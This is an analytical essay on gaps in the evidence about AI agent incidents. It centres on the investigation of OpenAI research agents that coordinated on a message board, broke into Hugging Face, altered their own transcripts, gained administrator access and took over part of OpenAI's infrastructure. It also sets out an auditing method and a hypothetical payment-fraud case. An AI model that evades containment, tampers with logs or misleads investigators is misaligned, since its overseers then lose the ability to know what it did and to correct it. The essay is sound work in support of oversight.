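From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. The two figures differ because having an agent's transcript does not mean having all of it. Some messages dated from after the point where the agent's transcript stopped. Two dated from a stretch that a reset of the agent's container, the closed environment in which it worked, had wiped. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because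 one message fits two categories.)

A sample of 100 is barely large enough to support these claims. With one untraced message in 100, the team could be 95% confident that no more than 4.7% came from agents outside its set. For the activity, the plausible range around 93% is about 86% to 97%. These ranges account only for sampling error. They do not allow for mistakes by the AI agent that did the tracing, and in a few cases it identified only the likely writer.

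The sample also came from the board, so an agent that joined the attack without posting there could not be in it. OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, which made a good match with the board's messages likely. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that the team had transcripts from nearly all the agents that used the board, but much weaker evidence about agents that did not.

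### What the larger set revealed

After the second visit, the investigators understood the main types of message and some of the agents' reasoning, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on the third visit that agents used it as a name. The best-known agent with that name had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

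Once the team had accounted for nearly all the writers, it could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and follow a project from the first request to the result. It also became more confident that each name on the board usually belonged to a single agent. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that the team's view of the incident had changed greatly over the six days, and that it had understood the agents' complex organisation only on the last day. The team also found that agents had altered some of the transcripts, and a successful alteration might leave no sign in the transcript itself.

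All of this was missing from the investigators' first draft, but most of the data already existed when they wrote it. On August 3 they had sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of transcripts. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take substantial extra time, and later put together a somewhat narrower set. The gap was due to limits on access and effort. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its account would have been based on perhaps 30% of the relevant activity. The team did not know how complete its data were, and had warned of this possibility.

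### Which gaps somebody could have closed

The outside team was allowed to analyse only what OpenAI supplied, within the questions and dates both sides had agreed. OpenAI could use anything on its own systems, so it may be able to fill several gaps that the team could not fill under those terms.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. However, agents often learned the time during a run, for example by running a command that prints the date or from the reply of a web server they were not supposed to be able to reach. The team used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If step 100 took place at 14:00 and step 120 at 14:10, step 110 would get the time 14:05.

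To test this method, the team hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where a hidden time is easy to estimate. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points among them were right to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes. The gap was contingent, since OpenAI evidently could find exact times, and most of the missing times could be estimated precisely enough for a history of four days.

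The containers in which the agents worked sometimes reset. A reset deleted the most recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, so neither contained a record of what the agent had just done. Messages on the board survived. The two sampled messages from a wiped stretch came from the same agent, which later noted in its chain of thought that it had found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

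Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what these agents did after they discovered the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they believe was too high. OpenAI had their reasons redacted, so readers cannot check the correction. The gap was probably avoidable, because OpenAI could have copied each step to another machine as it happened. Investigators can use the board to recover what an agent posted during a wiped stretch, but reasoning that left no trace there or anywhere else is lost.

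The agents also communicated through outside services and other parts of Artifactory, where an earlier board had been running for five hours before the main one began. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory. The team's impression was similar, but it did not check carefully. This 95% is separate from the figure for agents and does not come from a random sample. The team learned of the other channels from transcripts where agents mentioned using them. The missing messages are a contingent gap, because copies of those channels would fill it. The team would have missed any channel used only by agents outside the 1,300 transcripts.

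Agents had already used Artifactory to exchange messages in May and June. On July 6, after a security alert, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, and it told the investigators that the switch had erased the old messages. The investigators saw one transcript but no messages from before that date. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline on July 5. If that storage includes the old messages, they are recoverable.

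Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory by the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so they may have been able to edit or delete messages. In the transcripts, the team found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded, and it thinks significant changes are unlikely. But the transcripts end on July 13, and if an agent had cleanly removed a message on July 19, the copy would look the same as if nobody had written it. An earlier copy, or a log on a machine the agents could not reach, would have shown whether agents had removed any messages.

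At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack. The investigators do not know why. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned that many of them were about to reach their budget limits. The attack faded afterwards, so judging how dangerous it was depends partly on whether the agents ran out of ideas or were cut short. The team did not examine the ends of these transcripts, but they might not have revealed much, because a program that another program shuts down usually has no chance to record what happened. The reason is more likely to be found in the system that starts and stops OpenAI's runs, so for OpenAI the gap is probably contingent.

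OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. They could not test, for example, whether an agent with the same task would have attacked Hugging Face if it had never found the board. This gap is structural for the investigators, but OpenAI could still run such a test because it keeps the weights in restricted storage, although it could not restore Hugging Face's systems to their condition in July. OpenAI has since built a new test of how readily models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness of its public product. This result is useful for understanding future runs, but it does not show what any particular agent would have done on July 11.

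OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. It also excluded the events of July 13 to 19, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told the New York Times that these events were probably more important for judging how serious the incident had been. The outside team could not have answered these questions from the data it was given, but a different agreement would have allowed it to investigate all of them. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period from May in less detail, but the outside team had not seen it before publication and did not check it.

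### Records that OpenAI did not control

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system four days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's description of the evidence in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions came from the logs of an outside sandbox, rented by someone else, that the agents had taken over and used as a base.

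These logs are valuable because they do not depend on OpenAI's transcripts. If somebody matched the 17,600 actions with those in the transcripts, the overlap could be used to estimate, by capture-recapture, how many actions both had missed. But an attack that did not pass through the sandbox, by an agent whose transcript is missing, would be in neither record.

The timeline also shows what is hard to learn from outside. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular, while the transcripts indicate that about 700 agents took part. It also inferred that the purpose was to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the chains of thought, came to a different view. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and most seem to have hoped to find out how it worked. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest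 hour. It judged that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' attempts.

Downloading files to study a scorer may leave the same traces on a server as downloading them to look for answers. The motive could therefore be a structural gap for Hugging Face but not for OpenAI, which has the agents' chains of thought. However, the chains of thought have not entirely settled the question. The investigators had no time to check the analyst's labels, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI has the same transcripts and still describes the agents as having tried to find or steal solutions.

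Other outsiders have worked from public traces alone. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five reports the nonprofit research lab published between September 23 and October 14, 2026. The first covered attempted hacks by AI agents that had left traces on urlquery.net, a public service for checking web addresses. A later one describes agents that apparently used aggressive methods to get public data from American and Canadian government websites. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* adds that, according to Transluce, agents apparently from OpenAI tried a crude attack on the US Department of Education's website and failed. OpenAI separately confirmed that one of its tools had accessed federal websites, and said it had collected only public information.

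Transluce could not attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. In two of its October reports, about searches of old newspapers and the analysis of a piano recording for a test question, both the model and its operator are unknown. Agents from two different companies could make the same request to a public website, so public traces may not be enough to tell them apart. The company that ran the agent could probably find the request in its own logs, if it knew to look.

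Public traces also can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Transluce can find only agents that used a service whose records anyone can read, and nobody knows what share of all agents that is. None of the three estimators can be used here without a second list, a detection rate or a random sample.

### Records that nobody had read

Under the definitions used here, a question that can be answered from an existing log is not a gap. But until somebody reads the log, the people in charge may know no more than they would without it.

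OpenAI had several early signs of what its agents were doing. According to its technical report, an internal team observed an agent using a message board around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and noticed that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew of and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the message board or what it meant. Some people had read the records, but the information did not reach others who needed it.

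OpenAI went back through millions of stored runs from training and testing only after the break-in. It had models search the chains of thought for similar behaviour, and improved the search once it knew what to look for. It found that during one training run that helped produce the research model, unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as frequent but become more serious. It also tested its automatic reviewer, which it offers to customers, on stored runs from the incident. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The reviewer already existed at the time of the incident and could have checked much of the evidence as it arrived.

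Anthropic has had the same problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe* reports that Anthropic's models broke into three other companies in incidents going back to April. Anthropic conceded that it would probably have caught the problem sooner if it had monitored its test logs more closely as they came in.

Many of the transcripts from July were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous" about the reasons the agents in the transcripts gave for their behaviour.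 The team searched all of the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but lacked the time to read much of what several of the searches produced. It also identified 5,855 files on the board, decoded 4,489 and looked inside far fewer.

One of the searches was for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. If the 1,300 transcripts were a random sample and the search recognised every warning, this result would imply that fewer than about 0.23% of agents give one. But OpenAI chose the transcripts for their connection with the incident, so they are weak evidence about agents in general. The search may also have missed warnings, since another of the 12 searches missed several examples of what it was meant to find. The result is still strong evidence that warnings were rare among these agents, because a search that caught even half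 of them would probably have found some if they had been common.

OpenAI has continued to find incidents by reviewing its old logs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), published on September 16, also reported that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical, although it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

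The fall from six to four does not indicate that the review is nearly complete, because OpenAI may have searched different logs or looked for different things each time. Two teams could better estimate how many incidents remain unfound by searching the same logs separately and comparing their lists. But if both teams used the same model to read the logs, they would tend to miss the same incidents, and their estimate would be too low.

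## What auditors should ask for, record and report

An outside auditor usually has a few days or weeks, and a list of questions they haven't been able to answer from the records. For each one, they have to decide whether to search further, ask for more access or report that it will remain unanswered.

### Five checks for each open question

The auditor should first write down the exact question, the run it concerns and the permitted methods. "What did the agent do with the letter?" is too vague to classify. "Which servers did the agent's script contact between 10:30 and 10:35?" is precise enough. Five checks follow:

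1. Does a record with the answer exist that nobody has read? If so, there is no gap.
2. Can someone work out the answer from surviving records or by repeating a computation? If so, they should do it before the traces expire.
3. Would a permitted instrument have captured the answer? The auditor should name the instrument and, if possible, plant a similar event to test it. If it would have worked, the gap is contingent.
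4. If no instrument comes to mind, what argument rules out every permitted one? With a sound argument, the gap is structural.
5. Would wider access change the verdict? If so, the auditor should find out who could grant it and how long the evidence will last.

If the auditor finds neither an instrument that could have recorded the missing information nor an argument that no instrument could have, the report should call the gap unclassified. Otherwise a reader may take "we found no way to know" to mean that no way exists.

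### An agent that paid the wrong account

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On March 3, the agent receives an e-mailed letter, apparently from a timber supplier, announcing a new bank account. The agent runs a script to convert the letter to plain text, then asks an outside verification service whether the account is genuine. The account belongs to a fraudster, but the service replies "verified". The agent then prepares a payment of €48,000, and a manager approves it.

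The company notices on March 10, but the auditor doesn't start until April 20. The auditor may examine everything on the company's computers and run new tests of the agent through the model provider's ordinary interface, but may not examine the computers of the provider or the verification service.

The first two checks settle two questions. The payment software's log, which nobody had opened, contains the name of the manager who approved the payment at 10:42. The transcript contains only the letter's file name, but the mail server still has the letter, and the letter's hash matches one the harness saved.

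The log doesn't show how long the manager looked at the request. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial for people who handle electronic evidence, mentions this kind of omission. A company that logs only a name and an approval time can prove that a person approved something, but not how long they looked at it. The wholesaler's software could have logged when the request appeared on the manager's screen, so this gap is contingent.

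The missing record of the script's connections is also a contingent gap. The company's firewall logs outgoing connections and keeps each entry for 30 days. When the auditor makes the script contact a test server, the connection appears in the log. The entries for March 3 expired on April 2, but anyone at the company could have saved them during the 23 days after the fraud came to light.

No instrument on the company's computers could have shown what the verification service compared the account with. The service does the comparison on its own machines and, according to its documentation, sends the same reply after the same delay whatever source it used. If that is right, the gap is structural. The service's own logs, which it keeps for a year, may show which source it used.

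The auditor also wants to know whether the harness gave the agent a saved memory about the supplier. The company has replaced the harness since March. Nobody knows whether the old version could log memories, so this gap stays unclassified.

Finally, the letter was marked "urgent", and the company asks whether the agent would have prepared the payment without that word. That run never happened, but the auditor can test the agent 100 times with each version of the letter. It prepares the payment 71 times with the word and 38 times without it. The difference is 33 percentage points, though because of chance the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 46 points. The result also depends on the provider still running the same model under the same name.

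The auditor's statement of gaps might look like this:

The wholesaler permitted the use of all records and software on its computers, and new test runs through the provider's interface. The recorded date is April 24.

| Question about March 3 | Verdict | Grounds | What could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the manager look at the request? | Contingent, lost | The software has a setting for this, and it was off | Turning the setting on for future payments |
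| Which servers did the script contact? | Contingent, lost | The firewall listed a test connection, but its March entries have expired | Keeping the list for longer |
| What did the service compare the account with? | Structural | The comparison ran elsewhere, and the documentation describes identical replies | The service's logs, until next March |
| Did the harness supply a saved memory? | Unclassified | Nobody knows what the old harness could log | A copy of the old harness |
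| Would the agent have prepared the payment without "urgent"? | Structural | That run never happened | Tests, which give an average effect only |

Auditors should report the grounds for each verdict as well as the verdict itself, because another auditor needs them to find a mistake. ComplexDiscovery recommends a similar standard for any claim about an agent, which is that whoever makes it should be able to say what evidence would prove it false and where that evidence would be. For the verification service, that evidence would be reply times that differ between sources.

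### The cost of each mistake

If the wholesaler mistakenly calls the script's connections unknowable, it has no reason to keep the firewall's list for longer or to ask why nobody saved it in March. The same information will then be missing after the next fraud. The mistake does even more harm while the list still exists, because people who think a question can't be answered don't hurry to save the evidence.

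The opposite mistake would be to treat the verification service as a logging problem. The wholesaler might buy a monitor for all its network traffic, which would record the request to the service and the word "verified" but leave the same gap. Its directors might then assure customers that they record everything the agent does, and an auditor who found nothing unusual in the larger log might believe them.

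A company can act sensibly before it knows which kind of gap it has. Let p be the probability that a proposed instrument would close the gap, a the cost of going without an instrument that works, and b the cost of installing one that does not. Installing it has the lower expected cost if

p·a > (1 − p)·b, or equivalently p > b / (a + b).

If a is €90,000 and b is €10,000, the company should install the monitor even if its chance of working is only slightly above 10%. But buying a monitor doesn't show that it can capture the event, so the gap stays unclassified until someone tests the monitor. The cost b should also include the effect of any false confidence the purchase creates.

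The remedies for contingent gaps are instruments, longer retention and an alert when an instrument stops recording, such as the one OpenAI added after its audit log failed. As soon as people suspect an incident, they should suspend automatic deletion and copy the records that will expire soonest. They must do this before the five checks, which may take weeks.

For a structural gap, the company can change the design. The wholesaler could switch to a verification service that names its source in a signed reply, which would make the same question answerable next time. It could also limit the agent's use, for instance by having an employee call the supplier before any payment to a new account. If it does neither, it should state that it trusts the service's answers and cannot check them.

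### Who benefits from calling something unknowable

A company that failed to keep a log has an obvious reason to prefer the verdict that the gap is structural, and a seller of monitoring software has a reason to prefer that it be contingent. Some researchers think bias toward structural verdicts is common in technology.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. Even if its mechanism is hard to follow, somebody built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough. Outsiders can examine that decision and compare the system's inputs with its outputs. When the people affected by a system can't understand it, Kroll blames the choices and power of those who control it. His example is online advertising, where it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. He considers this a design choice, since the companies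 find plenty of money to build and maintain systems that make a profit.

His argument applies well to the verification service, because the wholesaler chose to buy a service that answers in one word. It also suggests that auditors should request a document giving the company's reasons for believing the agent was fit to pay invoices. If the wholesaler had tested the agent only with genuine letters, the auditor would learn something important about the fraud without any log from March 3.

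Kroll acknowledges that some programs are difficult or impossible to examine for mathematical reasons, but says that designers can avoid these limits. They often can when designing the next system. For example, if an agent has no tool for sending files, auditors don't need a general theorem to tell whether it will send one. But redesigning the system in April can't establish what the agent would have done on March 3 if it had been given a different letter. Kroll also relies heavily on validation and testing, but he wrote in 2018, before auditors had to worry about models that recognise tests.

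Alondra Nelson, who leads the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, argues that AI companies blur epistemic uncertainty, about things that more research could reveal, with stochastic uncertainty, about things that are inherently unknowable. This lets them present their own secrecy as a technical necessity, she argues in the abstract published in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026). Nelson calls this "algorithmic agnotology", after the historian Robert Proctor's word for the strategic production of ignorance. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, a blog post about another of her talks, gives examples of what companies know but withhold, including internal monitoring logs and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

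Nelson's distinction is close to the one between contingent and structural gaps, but randomness is not the same as unknowability. Software draws a model's tokens at random, yet anyone with the transcript knows which ones it drew, so the model's randomness is a poor reason for a missing record. Even if the verification service follows fixed rules with no randomness, the auditor still can't learn what it checked.

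Her criticism also shows how a company could abuse the word "structural". If it refuses to show anyone its monitoring logs, an auditor limited to public documents can correctly call the resulting gap structural, even though the company created the limit and could remove it. Auditors should therefore record in the statement of gaps who set the permitted methods, so that readers can tell a gap that comes from the contract from one that would remain with full access.

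It is harder to show that companies blur the line on purpose. The ComplexDiscovery tutorial works through a similar dispute, in which a fictional student claims that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. The tutor accepts that somebody designed the log and decided what it would include, but rejects the assumption about their motives. This leaves the student with the narrower claim that lawyers should ask how the log was designed. An auditor can likewise ask for the logging settings without accusing anyone.

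Others emphasise limits that openness alone would not remove. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that science lacks reliable methods to minimise this problem. Better methods could change that, whereas no discovery could remove Holland's problem of the missing outcome.

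A developer that says nobody can know what its agent would have done is right about the single run, but the statement can mislead because the developer could still publish the results of reruns. The auditor can accept the limit and still ask for reruns.

### Why a company should not record everything

Keeping every record would close many contingent gaps, but it would create new risks. The wholesaler's agent reads bank details, complaints and perhaps messages about employees' health. If it handles 400 e-mails a day, six months of full transcripts would contain copies of about 73,000 e-mails, which more people could read and a thief could steal all at once. Logs can also contain passwords and keys, which an attacker could use to get into other systems.

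Courts face the same conflict when they order companies to preserve evidence. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court in the copyright litigation against OpenAI first issued a broad order to preserve data from then on, and the parties later negotiated a narrower arrangement that replaced it.

The definition of a contingent gap suggests how to record less. An instrument only has to distinguish runs that give different answers to the question. A monitor can establish which server a script contacted by recording the address and the time, without the contents of the message. Software can establish how long a manager looked at a request by recording two timestamps. A hash of the letter the agent read is enough to check whether a letter somebody produces later is the same one.

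The company has to guess in advance which questions auditors will ask. A list of addresses won't help an auditor who wants to know whether the agent sent out a customer's bank details. As a compromise, the company can keep full contents for a short time, encrypted with a key that the team running the agent does not hold, and extend the period only if an incident is suspected. This protects more people, but it fails if nobody suspects anything until the period is over. The company should therefore list the questions it has chosen to leave unanswerable and give its reasons, so that an auditor who finds such a gap can judge the choice.

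### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but these duties do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs. Article 26(6) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

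According to ComplexDiscovery, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed all three. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, such as software for screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Other parts of the act, including a right to an explanation of some decisions, have applied since August 2, 2026.

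Six months is much longer than the 30 days that the wholesaler's firewall kept its list. But an agent that pays invoices may not count as high-risk, and a firewall's list may not count as the AI system's log. The duty to record events also does not specify how much detail each entry needs. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, might help. Its final draft went to a vote on August 28, 2026. Even a log that meets every requirement could contain only the word "verified" for the step the auditor cares about most.

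New York's RAISE Act covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power used to train them. According to Matias and Zhang, it requires safety and security protocols, testing, regular audits and reporting processes. It also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

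An incident report tells officials only what the developer chose to include, which may not be enough to classify a gap. Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for AI incidents. Two developers could therefore both report a log as "not available" and mean different things. A useful standard would require developers to state whether they never recorded the information, deleted it or had no means of recording it.

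The developer may also have nothing to report, because it normally can't observe what happens when a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use a system. In the invoice case, the model's developer, the wholesaler and the verification service each have a different part of the record. Matias and Zhang also want the law to consider an agent's autonomy and tools as well as the cost of training. They think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports cheaper to file.

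Lawsuits can also provide evidence, since courts can order parties to produce documents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can let an investigator use more methods, but it can't restore a log that the company deleted before the case began.

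### What investigators need to see

METR proposed in July 2026 that AI companies track incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether a particular training run reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would work.

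METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, examine complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. More thorough investigations could also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

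This access would close many gaps but would not always be enough to classify the rest. A transcript that the company considers complete may still have missing stretches, as METR and Redwood found when container resets had erased some of the agents' activity. To tell whether a logger could have caught a missing event, investigators need a list of the loggers and what each can reach, the history of their settings, and the deletion schedule. They also need permission to plant test events. Interviews could supply some of this information, especially if investigators can speak to the engineers who maintain the logs.

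In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such an incident is a structural gap for evaluators who may test only the finished model, because they would need earlier access, rather than better tests, to catch it.

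Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That may well be enough to find out what Anthropic's loggers could record. But customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits, so METR can't check for itself what an agent did with a customer's files. It also can't calculate a model's opaque serial depth, a measure of how much the model can compute between readable words, unless Anthropic supplies the necessary figures. Both gaps result from METR's terms of access, although Anthropic could close the second and perhaps the first.

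Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish. If one of their reports mentions no gaps, readers won't know whether the evaluators found none or Anthropic objected to a passage describing them.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro reports that they will receive what each evaluation needs from a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. These are the right materials for classifying gaps, because an assessor can read a monitor's code to learn what it can capture. METR will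 examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo's part comes closest to addressing structural gaps. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. One of the four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. To answer that, Apollo will need examples where it knows from evidence other than the chain of thought that the model attempted subversion. If it counted only attempts that monitors had already caught in the reasoning, all of them would seem detectable.

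Critics think OpenAI's programme is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Both restrictions make gaps harder to classify, because an engineer who switched off a monitor may have mentioned it only in a message to a colleague. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's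 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Evaluators' independence also matters, because someone who depends on a company's goodwill may too easily accept its claim that a question is unanswerable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

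OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. When the reason is security or intellectual property, the information probably exists and wider access would help. "Technically infeasible" could mean that nobody recorded the information, that somebody deleted it, that retrieving it would take too much work or that no instrument could have captured it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the times of the agents' actions were missing because retrieving them would have taken too much work, since OpenAI could look up individual ones. Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, so whenever OpenAI cites technical infeasibility, Apollo can ask which of the four meanings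 applies and publish the answer.
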